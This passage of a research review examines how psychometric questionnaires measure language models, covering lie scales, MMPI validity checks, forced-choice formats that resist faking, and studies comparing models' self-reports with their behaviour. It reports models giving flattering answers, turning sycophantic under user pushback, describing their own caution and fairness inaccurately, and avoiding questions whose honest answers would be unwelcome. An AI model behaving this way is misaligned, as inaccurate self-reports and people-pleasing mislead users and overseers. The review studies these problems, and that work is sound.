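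The judges were less reliable at deciding whether a reply committed to anything. Huang agreed with them on this 88 and 78 per cent of the time in a blind check of 120 cases, chosen to include many difficult ones. The correlation of 0.87 shows that the two methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but one method could still produce results more favourable to action throughout.

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can also correct its preference for particular options statistically. Bhatt and Ivanova take a calibration set of about 100 questions whose correct answers are evenly divided among the options. They average the log probability that the model gives each option across these questions, then subtract that average from the option's log probability on each new question. Suppose the averages are −1.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no", so the model generally favors "no". On a new question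 the model gives −1.2 and −0.6, so it would normally answer "no". After the subtraction the values are +0.3 and −0.1, and the answer becomes "yes" because the model favored "no" by less than it usually does.

Before the correction, Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91 per cent of the time on a set of reading questions. The correction made the split almost even and raised accuracy from 59 to 88 per cent. On four-option knowledge questions, where the bias was already small, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

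This method is hard to apply to psychological tests because no one knows the correct answers to a personality inventory. If a model would express disapproval of most of the actions in a test even without the bias, subtracting its average answer would erase that disapproval along with the bias. Pairs of opposite questions might substitute for known answers, since one question in each pair should get a "yes", but only if the pairs are true opposites. Developers also often withhold the probabilities of their proprietary models.

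Researchers also cannot calculate a correction once and rely on it elsewhere. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a reused correction as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Corrections applied to a different set of questions succeeded in 22 per cent of cases, and those applied to a related model or a different prompt format succeeded in only 10 per cent.

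## Questionnaires designed to detect or resist flattering answers

Balanced wording and shuffled options can't detect a respondent that reads every question and picks the answer people would most approve of. Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, largely because job applicants and patients often have a reason to look good. Some add questions that only a respondent trying to look good should agree with, and others rewrite the questionnaire so that no answer is more flattering than another. Researchers have now tried both methods on language models.

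### Claims that are too good to be true

Social desirability scales, also called lie scales, ask about rare virtues. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) gives the examples "I don't gossip about other people's business" and "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". Somebody might truthfully agree with one of these, but a person who agrees with twenty is probably exaggerating. The Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960 has 33 such items. Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, from 1991, has 40 and gives separate scores for impression management and self-deception. According to the encyclopedia article *Social-desirability bias*, researchers sometimes discard high scorers' answers or adjust their other scores.

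Another tool is instructed faking, in which the same people take a test once honestly and once while trying to look good. PsyPost's *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* describes a recent example in which about half the participants answered honestly first and the rest faked first. The difference between the two scores shows how easy the test is to fake, but not how much people fake without being told to. Smith and Ellingson (2002), in *Substance versus style*, argued that such instructions exaggerate the distortion seen in practice.

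### A flattering respondent or a good one

A person who scores high on a lie scale may be exaggerating or really be unusually decent. Psychologists call these the style and substance interpretations, and Perinelli (2026) still describes the question as open in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*.

Much of the evidence that social desirability scales measure real traits comes from people who know the respondent. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses and found that the scales measured substance more than style. De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig, in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, made a similar comparison with 1,106 students and their friends, relatives or partners, and interpret impression management scores as a sign of honesty and humility. Lanz and colleagues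 object that friends and spouses tend to give generous ratings too. *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015) avoids that problem by measuring cheating. People took an impression management scale when they had little reason to impress anyone, then did an anonymous task in which cheating paid, and those with low scores cheated more.

Other evidence supports style. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, 119 army officer trainees generally scored higher on desirability scales as applicants than three years later, when they had their places. But the trainees who scored highest as applicants also tended to score highest later, as they would if the scales partly measured a lasting trait. Lanz and colleagues describe an experiment by Müller and Moshagen that found similarly mixed results. People with high scores showed a larger gap between what they said they would give away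 in an imaginary game and what they gave when the money was real, yet they also cheated less.

Lanz and colleagues then combined 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had completed a desirability scale and played an economic game in which they could keep or share money. They reasoned that scores should correlate negatively with generosity if the scales detect flattery and positively if they detect virtue. The correlation was 0.04. The negative prediction is doubtful, since people who exaggerate their generosity aren't necessarily less generous than others. Even so, the scores account for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in generosity, so they are of little use for deciding whose claims to believe. Lanz and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the scales.

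In Perinelli's six-year study of 2,648 Dutch adults, desirability scores were about as stable as a personality trait and were associated with the Big Five and job satisfaction. This suggests that the scores reflect more than a passing reaction to a survey. They could still reflect a lasting habit of self-flattery, which could also raise people's ratings of their personality and their job.

The dispute is even harder to settle for a language model, because a lie scale works only if few respondents have the virtues it lists. "I never take things that don't belong to me" is a suspicious claim from a person, but a chatbot that has never had the chance to steal can make it truthfully. A model trained to be considerate might also be right to claim that it never hesitates to help, so correcting its other scores for a high lie score could penalise it for being helpful.

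Psychologists made some progress in detecting flattering answers by asking people's spouses and by watching for cheating. Both methods have equivalents for language models. In place of spouses, Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had other models rate a model's personality and found that their ratings matched human judgments better than its self-reports did. In place of a cheating task, researchers can compare a model's answers with what it does.

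### The MMPI's validity scales

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a clinical test of 567 true-or-false statements with several built-in checks. The lie scale, L, counts denials of common faults, and the defensiveness scale, K, detects subtler denials of problems. Two other scales detect carelessness. VRIN counts inconsistent answers to related statements, and TRIN detects indiscriminate "true" or "false" answers.

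*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) gave the test to many models, most of them open. Each model answered as 100 short personas, such as a vegetarian who works in advertising, and saw one statement at a time. The researchers then added a description of a psychological tendency, such as having many fears, in a strong, weak or opposite form.

The researchers conclude that the MMPI is valid for language models, mainly because the character descriptions moved the scores in the expected direction. In large instruction-tuned models, this happened in 98 to 100 per cent of cases for the strong descriptions and 95 to 97 per cent for the opposite ones. But the strong description for the fears scale mentions being afraid of the dark, heights and "many other things", so a model only has to apply what it has just read. The result shows that models can play a described character consistently,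 but not what their scores mean without the description.

Their second argument is that alpha was mostly around 0.8, as it is in people. Meyer and colleagues showed that a shared answering habit can produce values that high.

The checks for careless answering are more convincing. They can identify models whose answers are not worth interpreting, even if the rest of the test is in doubt. TRIN flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96 per cent of the time, and alpha was unreliable in models whose VRIN score exceeded 80, the usual cutoff for people.

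There is much less support for using L and K to detect flattery. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that models' averages differed too much from people's for the human norms to apply, so they used the models as their own norm group:

T = 50 + 10(x − μ)/σ

Here x is the raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across 41 models, including scores from their answers with the added descriptions. LLaMA-2 7B Chat's L score of 67 therefore means it denied more faults than the average model. If every model made the same number of implausible claims, they would all score 50 and none would look suspicious.

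Instruction tuning also affected L inconsistently. The score was higher in the tuned version of LLaMA-2 7B (67 against 54) and Qwen2.5 72B (54 against 38), but lower in Gemma 7B (42 against 51) and Mixtral (59 against 66). Answering habits probably explain some of this. Because L counts denials, a model that says "true" to everything will score low and look candid. Falcon-7B Instruct had one of the lowest L scores, at 38.

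K correlated at 0.74 and 0.81 with the length of models' answers on two sets of reasoning questions. Vasiliuk and colleagues present this as a link between defensiveness and behaviour, but chat training could easily make a model both wordier and more likely to deny problems. Judging by the p-values, the correlations are also based on only about 11 models.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

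In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent compares statements about different traits and chooses the more accurate one. If both are equally flattering, wanting to look good gives no reason to choose either. Several meta-analyses have found that people fake less successfully on forced-choice tests than on rating scales.

The obvious way to score such a test is to give a trait one point each time the respondent picks its statement, but the scores then can't be compared between respondents. Suppose one person is extremely kind and very hard-working, while another is rather unkind and extremely lazy. Both would pick the statements about kindness over those about hard work, so both would get the same scores.

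Psychologists call such scores ipsative. On a test with 30 pairs, everybody gets a total of 30 points, so raising the score on one trait lowers the score on another. The fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits. If five scores have equal variance σ² and a fixed total, the variance of the total, 5σ² + 20rσ², must be zero, so the average correlation r is −0.25 whatever the traits are.

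In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave language models an early forced-choice test. They had six models rate the desirability of 120 Big Five statements on a ten-point scale, then grouped the statements into blocks of three, each statement from a different trait and all with ratings within two points of each other. The same models ranked the statements in each block by how well they described the model's nature as an AI. A trait's score rose by 1 when a model ranked one of its forward-keyed statements first and fell by 1 when the model ranked it last. Reverse-keyed statements were scored the opposite way. The models also rated each statement on its own from 1 to 7.

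Both formats gave high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues think the rankings are closer to the models' real character, but the scoring method is a simpler explanation for the difference. When all three statements in a block are flattering, their points add up to zero if calmness counts as a positive trait. A model that ranks diligence and kindness near the top has to rank something else last, and a statement about enjoying parties is a likely choice. Its extraversion score could then be strongly negative even if it would rate itself as moderately sociable.

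Li and colleagues also report a consistency index for each format, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | Rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.333 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.784 | 0.853 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 |

The rankings look more reliable for every model except GLM-4, but the two columns measure different things. For rankings, the index is how often a model put two statements in the same order when the researchers listed the block's statements in all six orders. It can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66. For ratings, the index is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap between forward-keyed and flipped reverse-keyed items. GPT-4o's 0.733 means a gap of 1.9 points, and Llama's 0.333 means a gap of 4.7. These are large response biases of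 the kind Meyer and colleagues later found. But they don't show that rankings are better, because a model can be insensitive to the order of a list and still tend to agree with everything.

The paper also says that forced choice is less affected by temperature. Its temperature experiment used only the forced-choice test, so there was no rating scale to compare it with.

### Matching thirty pairs

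Okada and colleagues matched their statements much more closely, replaced counting with a statistical model, and directly tested whether the format resists faking.

1. They started with 100 public-domain Big Five statements and dropped two about voting.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated how desirable every statement was for an adult, from 1 to 9, 30 times. The average of the 60 ratings became the statement's desirability score.
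3. An optimisation program searched for 30 pairs, each joining statements about two different traits, that made the largest gap in desirability as small as possible.
4. Without letting that largest gap grow, the program then minimised the sum of the squared gaps over all the pairs.

The program could use each statement only once. Every trait had to appear 12 times and every combination of two traits three times. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the pairs had to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. In the finished questionnaire, the two statements in a pair differed in desirability by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most. These are four of the pairs, with their desirability scores.

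| First statement | Score | Second statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure | 9.00 |
| Believe that others have good intentions | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully | 7.62 |
| Keep in the background | 4.70 | Do not like poetry | 4.63 |
| Cut others to pieces | 1.00 | Dislike myself | 1.02 |

The two raters agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.993). On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each rater's scores correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, so their judgments of what people approve of were close to human judgments.

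### From choices to comparable scores

Okada and colleagues drew five trait levels for each of their 50 invented people, using the correlations between traits found in humans, and turned them into short descriptions with words such as "very" and "a bit". Nine models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, played every persona, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give "a really good impression". Under each instruction, they rated the 60 statements separately from 1 to 7 and compared the 30 pairs on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is). This produces 81,000 answers in total.

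Okada and colleagues scored the pairs with Thurstonian item response theory. It assumes that each statement has a hidden appeal, μ, which depends on the respondent's trait level θ and on how strongly the statement reflects that trait, a:

μ = aθ

η = (μ_right − μ_left)/√2

P(answer ≥ k) = σ(η − κ_k)

For reverse-keyed statements, a is negative. The difference in appeal, η, determines how likely the respondent is to prefer the right-hand statement. Here σ is the logistic function, and each pair of statements has its own thresholds κ between the seven answers. The analysis estimates θ, a and κ together from all respondents' answers.

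Suppose the left statement is about agreeableness and the right one about conscientiousness, and a is 1 for both. A persona with an agreeableness level of 1 and a conscientiousness level of 2 has η = (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.71. If the threshold for leaning right is 0, the persona leans right with probability 0.67. A persona with levels of −2 and −1 has the same η, so this pair of statements can't distinguish the two personas any better than counting can.

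Other pairs can distinguish the two personas. If a is 1.5 for the right-hand statement, η is 1.41 for the first persona and 0.35 for the second, and the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.59. Pairing a flattering statement with an unflattering one is even more informative. With "respect others" on the left and "shirk my duties" on the right, η depends on the sum of the two traits instead of their difference. The sum and the difference together determine each trait, which is how the method can place respondents on a common scale.

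### The size of the shift

For each persona and trait, Okada and colleagues subtracted the honest score from the faked one. They then divided the average of these 50 differences by their standard deviation, and reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always meant a more desirable score. If a model's personas gained 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised shift would be 1.5.

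Nine models and five traits gave 45 shifts in each format. In the rating format, all 45 were large and towards the desirable end. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero.

| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of a model's average shift | above 0.5 | below 0.5, often below 0.2 |
| Correlation with the assigned traits | often higher | mostly 0.5 or more |

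Okada and colleagues treat shifts up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a test with shifts above 0.5. Every model's average shift was smaller with matched pairs, though some models still shifted noticeably. The drop was greatest for the models whose ratings had shifted most.

However, the traits estimated from matched pairs correlated less strongly with the ones the researchers had assigned. They consider a correlation of 0.7 strong and 0.5 acceptable. Most models stayed above 0.5, but at 0.5 the scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned traits.

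The standardised shift can misrepresent the size of a gain because it divides by the standard deviation of the gains. A small gain shared by every persona can produce a larger value than a big gain that varies between personas. Okada and colleagues say the shifts in the rating format are comparable to those of people told to fake, but that comparison holds only if the human studies divided by the same quantity. They also warn that those studies used many different tests.

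### What matched pairs can't measure

Matching may account for part of the improvement. In all 30 pairs, either both statements point towards the approved end of their traits or both point away from it. Twelve pairs join a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, as the researchers required, but all twelve involve neuroticism, the one trait named after its undesirable end. If that trait were scored as emotional stability, no pair would be mixed. The questionnaire therefore has no pairs like "respect others" against "shirk my duties", where the choice depends on the sum of two traits. Only differences in a can show how a respondent stands overall.

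A persona that is somewhat better than average on all five traits would therefore answer almost like one that is average on all of them. Faking by raising all five traits equally also barely changes the scores, because the questionnaire hardly measures the average level across traits.

The reported correlations with the assigned traits don't rule this out. Given the correlations between traits that Okada and colleagues used, about 45 per cent of the variation in the personas' traits comes from how good the personas are overall. A test that measured the shape of each profile perfectly but missed this overall level entirely would still correlate at about 0.74 with the assigned traits, which counts as strong on their scale. A better check would be to test personas that differ only in overall level and see whether their scores differ.

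Matched pairs are therefore better for comparing a model's traits, such as whether it is more careful than sociable, than for judging whether it is good. They also don't settle the dispute over whether favorable answers reflect flattery or virtue, because they remove most of the evidence of both.

### Other limits of the experiment

A model that makes a persona look good when told to is following an instruction. This shows that ratings are easy to fake, but it is weak evidence of how much a model flatters itself unprompted, as GPT-4 seemed to do when Salecha and colleagues gave it more items at once. The honest condition may not be a neutral baseline either, because its prompt also announces a personality questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues found that a similar announcement was enough to make GPT-4's answers more desirable. If this also happened here, both conditions would include that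 part of the bias, and subtracting one score from the other would remove it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the nine models under test, supplied the desirability scores, so the pairs may be better matched for them than for the Claude models. The human check used single adjectives, not the statements themselves. Scores at the ends of the scale may also hide real differences. "Cut others to pieces" and "dislike myself" both score about 1, the lowest possible. But developers train assistants to avoid harming others, so a model may be much more reluctant to choose the first. The raters judged what is desirable in an adult, which may differ from what is desirable in an assistant.

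Matching also depends on culture. Okada and colleagues advise collecting new desirability ratings before using the method in another language or country. Modesty, for instance, may be valued more in one place than another, so a pair that is balanced in English could have an obviously more desirable answer in translation.

The rating format supplied 60 answers per persona, while the pairs supplied only 30. Okada and colleagues point out that this puts the pairs at a disadvantage in recovering the assigned traits. It probably also makes the pairs look more resistant to faking, because noisier scores make the gains vary more, and the standardised shift is calculated by dividing by that variation. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the variance of the gains would have to rise more than sixfold to turn a shift of 0.5 into one of 0.2. Okada and colleagues suggest comparing the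 formats with equal numbers of answers and giving the same pairs to people.

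## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

A questionnaire's scores may not predict anything, even if its design prevents self-flattering answers. Criterion validity is how well a test's scores predict an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. The block-stacking test for job applicants, for example, has high criterion validity if applicants who score well turn out to be good workers. For a language model, the criterion is its behavior, such as how it answers users or which option it chooses in a game.

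Economists who ask people what they would pay for cleaner rivers can sometimes compare the answers with real payments. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply the economists' methods to language models and point out that models' answers can't be checked this way, because a model never pays. The nearest equivalent is to compare what a model says with what it does. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as acting, and different studies have used social media posts, card games, replies to users and choices in dilemmas.

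*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's scores on broad personality traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with any specific behaviour, while their stated intentions to do a particular thing correlate at about 0.47 with doing it. A model whose Big Five scores barely predicted its choices in one task would therefore not be unusual by human standards.

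### Assigned personalities in social media posts

The most favourable evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), whose peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five inventory, a second, 44-item inventory and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression, mood and creativity. Calculating correlations requires respondents that differ, so they gave each model 1,250 versions of the prompt, combining 50 short biographies (for instance, of a person who likes to remodel homes) with five introductions and five ways of presenting the answer scale.

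Scores from the larger models trained to follow instructions met the usual standards for human tests. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. In the six base models, which had no such training, the average was between −0.01 and 0.05. Scores on the inventory also correlated with scores on the other questionnaires as they do in people. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness score correlated at 0.74 with its score for valuing achievement.

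Serapio-García and colleagues count that last kind of result as criterion validity, but they recognise that one questionnaire is a weak check on another, since the same habits of answering could affect both sets of scores. They therefore added a writing task, for which they wrote 2,250 prompts. Each prompt combined one of the 50 biographies with adjectives that set one trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Four models took the inventory and wrote social media posts under these prompts, and a research tool that estimates personality from text rated the posts. The inventory scores and the ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

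Most of the variation in that correlation came from the assigned personalities. When Flan-PaLM played an extremely neurotic character, its posts were full of words like "hate" and "depressed", and the adjectives used to assign the character also raised its neuroticism score. The inventory can therefore measure how strongly a model is playing a role, and the role carries over into its writing. As with the MMPI results, it is unclear what the scores mean when the model has no assigned role.

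The comparison with people is also less favourable than it looks. A wider range of personalities produces a higher correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. If people's traits varied u times as widely as they do, and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, a correlation of r would become

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A spread 2.2 times as wide is enough to raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.67. Prompts that range from one extreme to the other could easily produce such a spread.

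The method can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour, as Serapio-García says in the announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, but the behaviour in this demonstration was close to self-description. A post in which an anxious character complains about a stressful day differs little from agreeing with "I get stressed out easily". Tasks in which the model has to choose something are a harder test.

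### Card games, stereotypes and disagreement

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave such tasks to 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models took a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (control over one's own behaviour). Their behaviour was then measured in four areas:

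- risk-taking, by how many of 32 cards the model turned over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them
- social bias, by how it paired names from two social groups with good and bad attributes
- honesty, by how well its confidence matched its accuracy on factual questions, and whether it gave the same confidence on review
- sycophancy, by whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed

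For most pairs of trait and task, there was an expected direction from research on people, such as agreeable people conforming more. Only about 24 per cent of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A few of the largest models did better. Qwen3 235B's associations matched the direction found in people 82 per cent of the time, GPT-4o's 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 64 per cent, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

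The researchers then told the models to be agreeable in some runs and used logistic regression to test how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophantic behavior each predicted whether a run had included the instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 52 (coefficient 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by about 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67). Across three styles of prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise raised self-reported self-regulation but did not reliably change risk-taking.

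The results for default personalities are weaker evidence of a gap than they seem. Each model's runs differed only in the system prompt, the temperature and the random seed, so there was little to make its traits vary. A person who filled in the same questionnaire 27 times in a day would also get slightly different scores, and we wouldn't expect those differences to predict how the person gambled. The persona experiment avoids this problem because the instruction changed the self-reports a great deal. It still relies on the assumption that an agreeable model should give way on a moral dilemma, though a model could reasonably be warm towards a user without changing its answer.

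### Asking about the task itself

The same team's follow-up addresses the complaint that Big Five traits are too broad. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an action from a person's intentions, attitudes, sense of control and sense of what others expect. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn cards over carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious. Eleven models answered these questions and did the tasks, either in one conversation or in two separate ones.

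The table gives the average correlation within models between self-report and behaviour. The last column shows how well each model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

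Within one conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, not far below the human figure for intentions, while Big Five scores reached no more than 0.07 on the same tasks. Precise questions therefore helped a great deal, as they do with people.

On sycophancy, however, the questionnaire seems to have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not. In Qwen 235B it almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of −0.96. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model asked to evaluate a way of acting tends to adopt it. Users rarely give a model a questionnaire before making a request, so the separate conversations are the more relevant test. In that test, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports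 and behaviour. Assigning the models 30 different characters usually made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine models.

Unlike in the other tasks, in the implicit bias task, the more firmly a model said that it intended to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. This held in both settings. The researchers compare this to people whose effort to suppress a prejudice backfires. Models may also exaggerate their fairness most where their bias is greatest. The correlation was stable at −0.66, so the self-report is informative, but a reader who took it at face value would draw the wrong conclusion.

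### A questionnaire written for models

All these tasks and traits still come from human psychology. If models don't differ along human lines, a questionnaire about human traits could fail even if models described themselves perfectly well. Contreras removed this objection by writing 300 items about things that models do: the 240 rating statements described earlier and 60 scenarios with four options each. The 25 models came from 17 developers. The five scales that came out of the rating statements were:

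- responsiveness: adapting to the user and giving structured, engaged answers
- deference: keeping to what was asked and withholding judgment
- guardedness: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: original and opinionated answers
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited one of these tendencies without requiring it. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people gave 906 ratings, covering 300 of the replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the replies except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the models.

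| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

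The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Human and model judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.51, so the replies contained differences that observers could see.

Noise in the ratings limits how high these correlations could be. The reliability of the ratings is the expected correlation between two independent sets of ratings of the same models. Even a perfectly accurate self-report could correlate with the ratings at no more than the square root of that reliability. For verbosity, this limit is √0.31, or about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71 per cent of it. For guardedness, the limit is about 0.79, but the observed correlation is slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as a little less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations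 above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above.

Contreras suggests that models may describe their verbosity more accurately than their caution because verbosity is easier to observe and carries less approval or disapproval. People's descriptions of themselves also agree best with others' descriptions of them on traits of that kind. If developers train models to present themselves as careful, a model might describe itself that way regardless of how it behaves. This would be a form of social desirability bias, but the evidence is a single, uncertain exception among five scales. The confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was also less closely related to the number of words a model wrote (0.12) than to how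 often it offered further help (0.35).

The study has limits that could hide a real relationship between self-reports and behaviour. Only four of the 20 requests targeted each scale, so the sample of relevant behaviour was small. The self-reports also varied with format, as the models' order on rating statements was unrelated to their order on scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. Part of the gap between self-reports and behaviour may therefore come from the difference between answering on a scale and writing freely, whatever the subject. Even so, alphas of at least 0.93 didn't guarantee that the scales predicted behaviour.

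### When the judge is also a model

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often have one model rate another's replies. For responsiveness, questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.53 with model ratings of behaviour and 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. A researcher who used only model ratings would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

Noise explains part of the difference, since people rated only 300 replies and the judges rated nearly all 2,500. But correcting for noise raises the human figure only to 0.26. Contreras thinks the judges and the self-reports may share an influence that doesn't affect human raters. Developers give most assistants similar post-training, which may teach them similar ideas of what a helpful assistant is like. A model trained hard towards that ideal would describe itself as closer to it in a questionnaire and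 also write replies in the style that model judges rate highly. People may care less about that style.

Contreras checked whether length, formatting or enthusiasm explained the correlation between self-report and judges. They don't, since the correlation rose to 0.67 when they were held constant. If a single quality lay behind all three measures, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. The observed correlation was only 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant (p = 0.042), with no correction for comparing several scales.

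The shared bias is therefore plausible but not established. The usual safeguards would not catch it, because adding judges or checking that they agree removes only the errors that differ between them. Model judges can still be useful. Here they agreed with people far better than self-reports did, and Huang and Hadfi found the same for personality ratings. The risk is specific to using them to validate what another model says about itself.

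### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. Several studies from 2026 apply the distinction to models' values.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a 40-item questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then presented 3,000 situations from Reddit in which people had asked for advice, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Across the ten values, the questionnaire scores correlated at 0.32 with how often the models chose the matching actions. For 47 people who did both tasks, the correlation was 0.41. With only ten values to correlate, these figures are very imprecise (a single correlation of 0.32 would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.39 to 0.79), so they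 don't show that models are less consistent than people.

The average person and the average model made almost the same choices in the scenarios, with a correlation of 0.99. This suggests that the gap between stated values and choices in both groups may come from the scenarios themselves. For example, the most sensible advice for someone with money trouble may express security, whatever the adviser values most in general. The models' choices were also so similar to one another (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00) that the scenarios could hardly be used to test whether a model that claims to value something more than other models do also acts on it more. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap, because when Huang and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that expressed a named value, the models were right 88.7 per cent of the time.

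The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model about the values in pairs, and the other from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers varied whether the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", and measured agreement between the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical.

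| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither part | varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in the stated part | much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both parts | near zero or negative for many models |

A model that must choose between privacy and creativity may have no preference and pick one arbitrarily, perhaps because it came first. That answer counts as much in the ranking as a firm one. If the model can decline when asked directly about its preferences, the ranking rests on the comparisons where it has a clear preference, and these better predict its forced choices in dilemmas. The models gave neutral answers to 48–100 per cent of the direct questions. When they could also decline in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, leaving too few choices for a meaningful ranking.

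Two extra answer options can therefore change whether the same models seem consistent. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat neutral answers as results instead of discarding them, since a model that answers "it depends" in both parts shows a kind of consistency. They also tried to make models' choices match their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking in its system prompt before the dilemmas. This often made the match worse, especially for Claude models.

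In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that hypothetical dilemmas don't reveal preferences, because nothing follows from the choice. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked. The models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 per cent of the time. A tendency to please can therefore affect what a model does as well as what it says about itself, and a model that showed this tendency in both would look consistent.

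Even coherent preferences may not predict how a model behaves in other settings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices between described outcomes correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of their other choices of the same kind. As the title indicates, those preferences did not work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model would take for itself.

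### Mismatches where flattery is an unlikely cause
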